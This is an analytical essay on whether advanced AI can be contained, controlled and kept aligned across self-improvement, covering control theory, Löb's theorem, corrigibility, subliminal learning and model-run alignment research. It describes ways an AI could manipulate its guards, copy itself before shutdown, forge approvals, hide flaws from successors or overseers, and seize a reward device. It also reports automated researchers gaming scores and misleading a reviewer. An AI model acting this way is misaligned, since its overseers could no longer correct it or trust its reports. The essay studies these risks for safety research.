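The combined system can never release anything that J rejects, so nobody has to understand the model or trust its aims. This guarantee holds for a model of any ability, provided that the model always stops and can't tamper with the filter. It is more a way of containing the model than of setting its aims, although Melo and colleagues call it alignment.

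The guarantee weakens once somebody turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The loop may never end, and J has judged only single outputs. Each of a thousand payments from a bank account might look normal, for example, but together they could empty it. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. Alternatively, designers could make delay costly by giving the agent the goal

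U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that rises with time t until it exceeds any possible reward. An agent with this goal eventually does best by stopping. But designers would first have to make sure that it really has this goal, which is the problem of setting aims again. A counter works whatever the agent's goal is, as long as the agent can't reset it. Whether either device would survive a redesign by the system itself is a further question.

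Halting also does not show that a program is safe. In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, the harmful act takes a finite time. A program that sends one instruction to a chemical plant and then halts could do great damage. Melo and colleagues recognise that halting only makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned. With a badly chosen J, the same method would produce a provably misaligned system.

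The hardest part is therefore J, which Melo and colleagues assume rather than construct. Suppose a system proposes a new pesticide. Whether it harms people depends on how it breaks down in rivers and how farmers use it, and none of this is in the output. If J only compares the formula with a list of known poisons, it will miss new ones. If J can predict the consequences, it may have to be about as capable as the system it is judging, which brings back the problem of trusting an AI overseer. A chatbot can decline to answer, but there may be no safe dummy output for a system that is landing an aircraft, because doing nothing would be unsafe.

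### The sealed box

The philosopher David Chalmers made a simpler argument about containment in *The Singularity* (2010). He considered running AI systems inside a simulated world from which no information could escape. He concluded that perfect containment would be impossible or at least pointless, because a system is useful to people only if it affects them, and it can influence them even if they only watch it.

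The argument is sound if containment means blocking all of the system's influence. But containment ordinarily means only limiting that influence, and how far people can limit it depends on what they ask for. If they ask for the prime factors of 8,051 in ascending order, there is only one right answer, and it is easy to check. The system can refuse to answer, but it can't hide anything by choosing between correct answers.

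Suppose people ask for a drug, and a million different molecules would pass their tests. The system can choose any of them, and people may know little about what else the chosen molecule does. An open conversation gives the system far more freedom. In 2002 Yudkowsky played the part of a boxed AI in two text conversations, and both times he persuaded the other person to let him out. Alfonseca and colleagues treat this as evidence that such a system could manipulate its guards, but the evidence is weak because Yudkowsky never published the conversations and the guards had little to lose.

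Yampolskiy once suggested letting a superintelligence give only yes-or-no answers. This would make manipulation harder, but if it falsely answered that a reactor design was safe, the result could still be disastrous. Containment therefore works best when people can check the answers, as with formal proofs, and worst for open-ended advice, which is much of what people would want from a superintelligence.

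### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Some writers think people couldn't correct a superintelligence because it could do more things than they have responses to. They appeal to the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. In its simplest form, the law concerns a regulator that tries to keep some outcome fixed despite disturbances. If each response works against at most one disturbance, the regulator can't handle more disturbances than it has responses. For example, a doctor with three antidotes, each effective against one poison, can treat only three of twelve poisons.

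The result is correct, but one response can often deal with many disturbances. A roof keeps out every raindrop, and cutting the power to a computer stops every program on it, however ingenious. Regulators can also reduce the number of disturbances beforehand, as a yes-or-no box does, or use machines to expand their own range of responses.

To prove from Ashby's law that control is impossible, someone would have to show that a superintelligence can always find an action that defeats every general response, such as copying itself elsewhere before anyone cuts the power. This may be true of an AI system connected to the internet, but it is false of even a superhuman chess program whose only output is its next move. Whether control is possible therefore depends on what the system can reach, which the law doesn't specify.

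Chin and colleagues use the law more modestly, counting requisite variety as one of four requirements for control. The others are the ability to set goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough agreement between the goals of the different parts. Variety in their sense includes how often and how quickly people can intervene, so a fire brigade with plenty of water but no station within an hour's drive doesn't have enough.

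### Complete control

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, collected arguments from many fields to show that people can't fully control advanced AI. He illustrated different kinds of control with a self-driving car whose passenger orders it to stop. A car that follows the order literally stops at once in the middle of the motorway. A second car pulls over at the first safe place. A third infers that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a service station. A fourth doesn't wait for orders and takes the passenger to the gym for the good of his health.

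Yampolskiy thinks people must give up either safety or control. The first car obeys but is dangerous, and the fourth may look after its passenger but takes control. However, most passengers would be content with the second car, which is much safer because it waits a few seconds before obeying. The example shows that safety and obedience can conflict, but not that every compromise between them is bad.

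He also described a paradox in which someone orders a perfectly obedient AI to disobey. If it obeys the order, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it obeys. So no system can carry out every possible order. But people can still control a machine that has this limit. They control lifts, for example, even though a lift can't go up and down at once.

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. If superintelligence is possible, Vingean uncertainty already rules out full predictability. But nobody has complete control in this sense over a dog, an employee or an aircraft, so the lack of it isn't enough to make superintelligence alarming.

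According to Yuan (2021), Alfonseca extended his conclusion to AI systems that are only as capable as people, and asked whether anyone could control a human being in all circumstances. Nobody could, but societies mostly manage to live with human beings by relying on laws, locks and the fact that no individual is much cleverer than everyone else combined, though a superintelligence might be.

### A chief executive in slow motion

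Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) is about that gap. Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power from people instead of giving it to them. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 435*, that the essay "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety".

According to Aguirre, people have meaningful control of a system only if they can comprehend it, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Changing its goals, overriding its decisions and shutting it down are ways of correcting it, and setting boundaries is a form of containment. Comprehension is a kind of understanding, which control doesn't always require.

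He gives three reasons why people would not have this control. A superintelligence would resist it, and would be a faster and better strategist than they are. Even one that shared their values would think too quickly and deeply for them to direct it meaningfully. And competing companies would hand over more and more decisions, which also makes it harder to limit the pace.

To illustrate the difference in speed, Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than she does. In one of her eight-hour days, the company works 400 hours, or ten working weeks. If she takes a two-week holiday, nearly two years pass at the office. By the time she has noticed a problem and chosen a solution, the company will probably have moved on.

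This is a good argument against relying on people to notice mistakes and then react. It is weaker against a veto. If the company can't sign a contract without her signature, it has to wait for her, however fast the rest of the business runs. But waiting would slow the company down, and a rival without such a rule could get far ahead. So the veto would be most likely to last if rivals had to accept one too.

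The East India Company had something like this problem. Around 1800, a letter from its directors in London took about six months to reach India. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, fought wars of conquest that the directors didn't want. London recalled him in 1805, but the company kept most of the territory he had conquered. Even this late correction was possible only because he still depended on Britain for money, troops and his career. A superintelligence might not depend on anything that people could take away.

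Aguirre's essay uses strong language, but he doesn't claim that control is impossible in principle. He allows that developers might achieve controlled superintelligence by building formally verified systems with extreme care and expanding them gradually, but argues that this would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) had already urged people to "close the gates" to superintelligence, which presupposes that they can still decide whether to build it.

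### When the less capable direct the more capable

People direct experts all the time, so greater ability doesn't always defeat control. Company directors appoint engineers who know far more about the products than they do. Judges decide cases that depend on DNA evidence they couldn't have analysed. Patients tell surgeons whether to operate.

A patient is protected largely because his surgeon usually wants him to recover. He can also sue, complain to the licensing body, or ask another surgeon for a second opinion. Although he knows less than his surgeon, he has the backing of courts and a profession that are much more powerful than the surgeon.

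Either shared interests or power can be enough without the other. A baby has no power over its parents, but they get out of bed for it every night because they care about it. Prison guards can hold a prisoner who is cleverer than they are and wants to escape, because they have walls, weapons and greater numbers. Where people have had neither shared interests nor power, agreements have often failed. The United States broke many of its treaties with Native American nations once it no longer needed their friendship or feared their strength. The two sides differed in power rather than intelligence, but the broken treaties are still a reason not to rely on a promise alone.

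These cases refute the general claim that a less capable party can never control a more capable one. They don't show that people could control a superintelligence, because it might remove the conditions that made control possible in these cases. A judge can hear experts for both sides, who have reason to expose each other's mistakes, but two copies of the same AI system might make the same mistakes or cooperate against the judge. A general who wants to overthrow the government has to win over many officers, any of whom might report him, while copies of one system with the same aims might not need persuading.

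Courts are also weak in this role because they mostly act after the damage is done. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that people use words such as "oversight" and "control" inconsistently, which could undermine efforts to supervise AI. A court that awards damages for a botched operation has overseen the surgeon without controlling the operation. The award discourages other surgeons from being careless, but this kind of deterrence works only if the court still exists after the harm and the wrongdoer has something to lose.

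Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a useful test for cases in between. They argue that handing decisions to AI systems isn't in itself a loss of power, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They also describe the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control. A widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because neither has an agreed scale and existing safeguards may be stronger than they currently need to be.

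### Ability without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the debate pays too much attention to intelligence and should focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They say a system can be highly capable without being powerful. They would therefore let AI systems become more capable but limit their power through audits, monitoring, fail-safes and narrow permissions, like those companies already use for software and staff.

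The physicists who built the atomic bomb are an example of ability without power. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender on published terms. They understood the weapon better than any politician did, but they had no say in the decision, and their petition probably never reached Truman.

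*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) develops a similar idea formally. Luuk defines an agent's control as the set of actions it can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. Even a perfectly intelligent agent has almost no effect on the world if this set is empty, while a stupid agent can do enormous damage if the set is large.

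Luuk tested this with a simulation in which agents search for discoveries, and more intelligent agents more often choose the best thing to try next. In a digital setting, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the hundred steps required slow outside approval, it finished only 2.8 times as fast, because both agents had to wait for the same approvals.

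The simulation assumes that intelligence can't shorten the wait. A real agent might persuade the people who give approval, forge their signatures or find a way around them. Luuk counts such moves as increases in the agent's control. That definition is consistent, but it leaves the main question open. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that ability and power are different, but a superintelligence might be able to use its ability to gain power.

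People could also surrender power gradually without changing any permissions. Suppose a company's AI system only gives advice, and the directors vote on every recommendation. If the advice keeps making money, a director who often votes against it might lose her seat. Once the directors approve everything, the system is deciding what the company does.

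## Whether aims and limits can survive repeated self-improvement

People might build a safe AI system and still end up with a dangerous one. In an intelligence explosion, each system would help build the next, and later systems might lack what made the first one safe.

John von Neumann considered a related problem in the 1940s. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), he thought that a machine below some critical size could only build machines simpler than itself, while one above it could build machines at least as complex as itself. His threshold concerned ability. Developers would quickly notice if a successor was less able than its parent, but they could easily miss that a more able one was a little less honest.

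### Small losses over many generations

Suppose each new system has a 99 percent chance of keeping some property, such as honesty towards its operators, and that the generations are independent. The chance that the property lasts for 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, each generation would need about a 99.9 percent chance of keeping the property.

This calculation assumes that nobody ever restores a lost property. Suppose instead that people check each system, and that the successor of a damaged system gets the property back with probability c. If xₙ is the chance that the nth system has the property, then

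xₙ₊₁ = 0.99xₙ + c(1 − xₙ),

and after many generations xₙ settles at c/(c + 0.01).

| Chance of repair in each generation, c | Chance that the system has the property after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 |

Even a mediocre repair process therefore helps a lot. But the chance that no generation loses the property is still 0.37, so repair is useful only if people can survive a temporary loss.

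A damaged system might also hide the damage or prevent its repair. If it deliberately corrupted all its successors, as Ord feared, the loss would be permanent. If each generation has a 1 percent chance of losing the property, and one loss in ten is permanent while people soon repair the others, the chance of avoiding permanent loss is about 90 percent over 100 generations and about 37 percent over 1,000.

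The loss rate may also change. Suppose it starts at 1 percent and halves with every generation because better systems are better at checking their successors. The chances of a loss then never add up to more than 2 percent, so the property has a 98 percent chance of lasting forever. If each system is instead harder to check than the one before, the loss rate could rise.

### Why an agent might protect its goals

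Omohundro's argument that an agent has a reason to protect its goal also applies to how it chooses a successor. A system whose goal is to cure diseases would judge a possible successor by how many diseases that successor would cure, so it would prefer one with the same goal. If this is right, goals could be more stable than the 99 percent calculation suggests, because each system would try to preserve them.

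An AI system may have a reason to pass its goal on to a successor but be unable to do so. The aims of present AI systems, so far as they have any, come from training and are spread over billions of numbers that nobody can read like a list of instructions. Such a system couldn't simply copy its goal into a successor with a different design. It would have the same difficulty setting the successor's aims that its human developers had setting its own, and it might reasonably decide not to build the successor.

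Goals can also be vague. Suppose a system wants to be "helpful", and its successor interprets the word slightly more generously in unclear cases. The first system might accept this, and the second might accept a similar change in the third. After fifty such changes, the result could be a goal the first system would have rejected.

Some of the properties people care about in an AI may not be goals. A model may refuse to help with a crime out of something like habit, without any aim of preventing crime. It would then have no reason to preserve the refusal in a successor, and one designed for efficiency might drop it.

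Keeping a system's goals perfectly stable through self-improvement helps only if the goals are good. A system with a harmful goal has just as much reason as one with a good goal to pass it on to its successors, and to resist anyone who tries to correct it.

### The Gödel machine

These difficulties are smaller for a program with an exactly specified goal. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

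The machine starts with one program that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function, which scores how well it can expect to do. It searches for new code and a proof that switching to it now has a higher expected utility than leaving everything as it is. When it finds both, it switches.

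If the machine does not rewrite itself, it keeps searching. The proof must therefore show that switching now is better than waiting for any rewrite the search might find later. This let Schmidhuber prove that each rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given the utility function and the axioms.

The machine can prove that a rewrite is worthwhile without working out exactly how useful it is. For example, if new code would double the speed of its proof search, it may be easy to prove that this is worth the brief time needed to install it. Schmidhuber also imagined a machine with a 100-year life that proves it should spend ten years building faster hardware.

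The machine may even change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is better according to the old one. Its aims would therefore survive any number of rewrites, whereas a 1% risk of losing them in each generation would leave only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of their surviving 100 generations.

However, the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove useful, which probably includes most improvements that engineers make. New AI designs usually catch on because they do well in experiments, not because somebody has proved they will work.

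The utility function may also be a poor measure of what people want. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine gains reward whenever two particular bits in its memory, which only the outside world can set, are both 1. If the machine could prove that seizing the device that sets these bits would bring more reward than doing its job, it would rewrite itself to do so, and by the theorem this rewrite would be optimal.

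Developers of real self-improving programs have given up the proofs and test the programs' rewrites instead. Zhang and colleagues describe several such programs named after the Gödel machine. One, the Darwin Gödel Machine, still depends on outside benchmarks and on criteria that people wrote. Such tests can show that a new version writes better code, but they provide little evidence about properties that nobody tests. Zhang and colleagues also found that most current self-improvement loops level off quickly, partly because models are bad at judging their own answers without outside feedback.

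### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so the machine can't establish this assumption from its own axioms, even if people are confident of it. This becomes a serious problem when one system has to decide whether to trust another's proofs.

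Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents. They called this "tiling", because the same pattern repeats from one generation to the next. Suppose that an agent acts only if its proof system, F, proves that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but can find much longer proofs. The agent can't predict the successor's actions, so it has to reason about them in general:

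1. The successor will act only if F proves that the action is safe.
2. If F proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

People who trust F would accept this. But the agent has to prove the second step within F, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. For any statement P, F can prove "if F proves P, then P is true" only if F can prove P.

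The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if F proves L, then P".

1. Suppose that F can prove "if F proves P, then P".
2. Now reason within F, and imagine that F proves L. F can check this proof, so it also proves that it proves L. From these two facts and the meaning of L, it follows that F proves P.
3. By the supposition, P is then true.
4. So if F proves L, then P. But this is exactly what L states, and the reasoning took place within F, so F has proved L.
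5. F can verify that it has proved L. Together with L, this gives a proof of P.

If P is "this action is safe", the agent can prove that F is right about the action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* point out that this is the judgement the agent wanted to delegate. It would have to check every action in advance, so there would be little point in building a more capable successor.

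The agent could add an axiom stating that proof system F is reliable. With this stronger system, it can approve a successor that uses F. But the successor lacks the new axiom, so it can't approve another successor that uses F. An agent that starts with 100 axioms of this kind, each stating that the system below it is reliable, can approve a chain of at most 100 successors, each with a weaker proof system than the last.

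If the agent instead just trusts any successor that reasons as it does, it may put off a task forever. Suppose it has to press a button at some point, and any day will do. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can wait. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014), which announced the institute's work on this problem, calls it the procrastination paradox. In the formal model behind that work, simple approaches either fell into the paradox or couldn't justify even obviously safe rewrites.

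Fallenstein and Soares's 2015 report *Vingean Reflection* treats the obstacle as part of the wider problem of how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent.

Löb's theorem rules out one especially strong kind of assurance, in which each agent proves that its successor's reasoning is sound by using that same reasoning. This doesn't show that self-improving AI would be unsafe or impossible. Present AI systems act without proofs, and engineers build successors without proving anything about them.

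### Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent that only needs to be confident in its successor may avoid the obstacle. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues developed the best-known theory of this kind of confidence, logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

The method works like a betting market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. Many simple programs trade these shares. The method sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If it always underpriced some recognisable type of statement, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying those shares, so the method has to correct the error in the long run.

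A reasoner of this kind comes to trust its own later beliefs without having to prove that its later reasoning will be sound. If it learns that it will eventually assign a statement a probability of more than 90 percent, it should already assign that statement about 90 percent or more.

This is only a partial remedy. The method takes far too much computing to be practical, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust* that the method's early beliefs can be almost anything. The method also concerns beliefs rather than aims, and two agents that agree on every fact may still want different things.

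Demski and colleagues looked for conditions under which an agent's way of making decisions would tile. They studied agents that follow updateless decision theory, choosing the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew their situation. They proved, under several assumptions, that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The theorem assumes that the world is "fair", meaning that agents do well or badly because of what they do, not how they think. Some such assumption is necessary, since otherwise someone could pay agents to change. The theorem also limits each self-modification to changing one response to one situation, which is far less than designing a new AI system.

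The theorem also assumes that the agent can estimate how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call their results sketches and expect that even improved versions would be "woefully unrealistic". The theorem also leaves open what an agent does when it is indifferent. If a safeguard doesn't affect its expected utility, the agent has no reason to either keep or remove it.

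A working note called *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption about later choices by allowing the agent to make errors in its estimates, as long as the average error goes to zero as it learns. This is more realistic, but it may not be enough for safety. An agent that makes a large error only at the 10th step, the 100th, the 1,000th and so on will make six in its first million steps. Its average error will still approach zero, even if one of those six is the decision to remove a safeguard.

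### Systems that accept correction

Each system could help people fix its flaws, so it would not have to pass on its aims perfectly. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a system that is willing enough to be corrected will tend to become more so. If it wants to do what its overseers would want, and they would want to know about its flaws, it has a reason to reveal them and to build successors that do the same. He described a broad basin of attraction, like a valley where a ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Developers would then only have to make a system willing enough to be corrected, without getting its aims exactly right.

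Let eₙ be the size of the error in the nth system, s the new error that each generation adds, and b the fraction of the old error that is left after a round of correction. Then

eₙ₊₁ = beₙ + s.

If b is 0.5 and the first system has no error, the error never exceeds twice s. If b is 1.1, because flawed systems make their successors slightly worse, the error passes 1,000 times s within 50 generations. Likewise, a steady source of neutrons in Fermi's pile gave a steady count only while k was below 1. In effect, Christiano claims that b is below 1 for a wide range of small errors.

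This is plausible for errors that both the system and its overseers can recognise. A model that gives outdated medical advice, for example, has no reason to defend it. But b could be above 1 for errors in the system's willingness to be corrected. Suppose a system wants its overseers' approval slightly more than it wants them to be well informed. It may learn to present its work so that they find less to object to. Its successors would then receive fewer corrections and perhaps inherit a stronger version of the same flaw.

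Willingness to be corrected may also be hard to pass on. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues studied an agent that is indifferent to whether people press its shutdown button. It has no reason to stop them, but it also has no reason to build a shutdown button into its successors. Christiano's system differs because it would aim to keep people in control, though nobody has shown how to give a system this aim reliably.

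Anthropic's recent experience gives some support to both sides. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased from one released model to the next, and thought that changes to its training were responsible. This looks like correction between generations, made by people who had time to do it. But Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this serious, and it added tests for the behaviour only afterwards.

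### A fixed verifier

People could also leave each new system's aims alone and check its behavior with a verifier that never changes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, sets out a plan of this kind. The plan has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines what must not happen; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

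The AI system could change to any extent between generations, because the verifier would check only the proof. A small program, such as Lean's kernel, can check proofs that are far too hard for the program's authors to find. The plan also avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem, since no system has to prove that its successor's reasoning can be trusted.

Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* similarly suggests that when programs can inspect and modify themselves, every modification should come with a proof. Such programs are hard to verify because the meaning of their code can change while they run, but Amin argues that progress in verification and language models makes the approach worth revisiting. A payment program, for example, might have to prove that accounts still can't go below zero after a change to its code.

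A fixed verifier replaces a small risk at each generation with one larger risk shared by all of them. If the world model and specification have a 95 percent chance of being adequate, and the verifier works, then the limits have a 95 percent chance of holding whether there are ten generations or a thousand. That is much better than 37 percent. But every generation shares any flaw, and more capable systems are more likely to find it.

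The world model is an obvious place for a flaw. A valid proof based on the Castle Bravo designers' model would not have protected the islanders from the fallout, because the model was wrong. A superintelligence might act in ways the people who wrote the model hadn't thought of. If they asked AI systems to improve the model, they would again have to trust those systems.

Writing the specification is just as difficult, because nobody has a formal definition of harm. Since safety is undecidable in general, the verifier would also reject many safe proposals, which would tempt companies to bypass it.

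These objections are much weaker for narrow tasks. Engineers may be able to write a good model and a clear specification for a chemical plant or a medical device, and most of the plan's early value would probably come from such uses. A verifier for AI research would have to cover code whose effects depend on what a future system learns, and those effects are much harder to specify.

### Traits hidden in training data

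Developers already train some AI models on text written by other models, so researchers can observe how traits pass from one model to another. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can pass through data that seem unrelated to it, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats and extends the experiment.

Researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000. They then trained a "student" model on these lists without telling it about the animal, and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was. In some cases the student had acquired the teacher's preference and gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

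A person reading the lists of numbers would find nothing to remove. Filtering the text might therefore not be enough if an AI system with a harmful tendency produced training data for its successor.

However, Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It occurred when they used LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was weak if the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. Some animals, such as dolphins, didn't transfer at all, and a Llama model they tested showed no effect.

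The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model gets before a conversation. In one case, the student was trained with a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 13 percent when the prompt was empty, close to its starting rate of 9 percent.

This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but it also makes such traits harder to test for. An auditor who used the empty prompt would have concluded that almost nothing was wrong. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains models for its customers, so it is unclear whether the title's claim covers the larger OpenAI models in which Cloud's group found the effect. A liking for wolves is also much simpler than a plan or a goal, so the experiments don't show whether a superintelligence could pass on its aims this way.

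Traits can also disappear when models train on model-written data. Suppose a model uses some word in one sentence out of 1,000, and developers train its successor on 1,000 of its sentences. The chance that the word is missing from all 1,000 is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and the successor may then never use it. Zhang and colleagues describe this loss of variety over generations, called model collapse, and cite evidence that even a small share of model-written text can cause it. In experiments by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), model collapse didn't happen when the training data still included the original human data. Rare cases disappear first, which matters for safety because some safeguards are needed only in rare situations.

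### AI systems that repair AI systems

If AI systems speed up AI research, they may also speed up the work of fixing alignment failures. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether language models could help align themselves. In August the company released a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner.

Chen and colleagues chose ten failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to harmful requests. For each, they took a small open model with plenty of room for improvement and had five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 try to improve it for up to 48 hours. The copies read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared their results. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions.

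Chen and colleagues scored a method on each test by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. A method that raised a model's result from 60 percent to 90 percent, for example, closed three quarters of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and they combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero for that failure.

According to Anthropic, the methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test that the automated researchers had never seen, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

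Chen and colleagues also gave 28 human safety researchers up to eight hours to propose ideas. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the humans worked on. The comparison favored the automated method, since the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of about 150 attempts.

The repairs may have made the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, but their samples were so small that a drop of up to about 11 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten of the chosen methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Chance could explain any one of these drops but probably not all ten, although some of the experiments shared a model, so the results weren't fully independent. A single loss of this size might not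 matter much, but if developers compared each generation only with the one before, they could let through a similar loss every time. They would also need to compare each generation with the first.

The study also monitored for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, an automated researcher reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have had some of the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that the automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

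The part of the study closest to recursive self-improvement had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8.

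This is a good sign that one generation of models could correct the next, since the weaker model did most of what Anthropic's full safety training had done. But Sonnet 5 was optimising its score on the same automated audit that produced the 65 percent, so the result may overstate how much the model's behaviour would improve elsewhere. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 points on a common index. Nobody knows whether a system could do the same for a successor that surpassed it by as much as a superintelligence would surpass people.

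The method also works only on failures that someone can measure. Chen and colleagues warn that there may be no test for a new or very rare failure, and that some failures might appear only after a system has worked on its own for days. If a flaw takes ten days to appear and a new generation arrives every week, the flawed system will have helped build its successor before anyone knows about the flaw.

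## What could hold the pace down: bottlenecks and deliberate brakes

A slower intelligence explosion would give people more time to find a flaw before the next generation of AI systems arrives. Bottlenecks such as a shortage of chips might slow it down whatever anyone decides. If they didn't, people would have to slow it down on purpose.

### Ceilings on ability and floors under the generation time

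Ord expects any explosion to end eventually, and lists several limits it might reach. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some facts, and couldn't predict every chaotic event. More resources might make it more capable, but the solar system has only one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.

An intelligence explosion might hit other limits before it reaches those set by physics. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible program. Training data lack much of what people know but never put into words. AI systems might also become too large and complicated to improve further. An explosion might stop well short of perfect rationality, although Ord points out that people often assume it would get that far. Two explosions might also stop at different levels.

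A ceiling determines where growth ends but has much less effect on how quickly capability gets there. If capability doubles every month, it reaches a ceiling a thousand times above the present level in ten months, and one a million times above it in twenty. Growth would also show little sign of the ceiling until capability was close to it. In a simple logistic model, the percentage growth rate is still 90 percent of its original value when capability has reached a tenth of the ceiling. Nearly all of the slowdown happens in the last three or four doublings.

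A minimum generation time would limit the speed of an intelligence explosion. Ord notes that the loops in AI development differ enormously in length. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, takes months. Rewriting the software that lets a model use tools and check its work can take seconds. AI systems might greatly shorten any of these loops, but Ord thinks each probably has a minimum length.

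He combines the floor and the ceiling into a curve with four phases:

1. Human researchers do the work, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI systems take over more of the work, so the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at a much faster machine pace.
4. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

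This curve assumes that each pass through the loop multiplies capability by about the same factor. If each pass added only a fixed amount, growth in the third phase would be linear.

The growth rate accelerates only in the second phase, but people would have the least time to react in the third. This is why Ord's warning about a plain tenfold speed-up matters. If AI advanced at ten times the old pace, a three-month safety review would take as long as two and a half years' worth of earlier progress, and a law that took two years to pass would come into force after twenty years' worth.

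### Whether scarce computing power would stop the loop

Chip factories take years to build, so the fastest kind of explosion would have to come from improving software while the stock of chips stays fixed. A common objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. A million automated researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting to use the same machines.

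*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily research labour can make up for a lack of computing power. Suppose the two matter equally and a laboratory begins with one unit of each. If σ is 2, increasing labour alone a hundredfold raises research output about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, the same increase raises output only 1.98-fold, and no amount of labour can raise it more than twofold.

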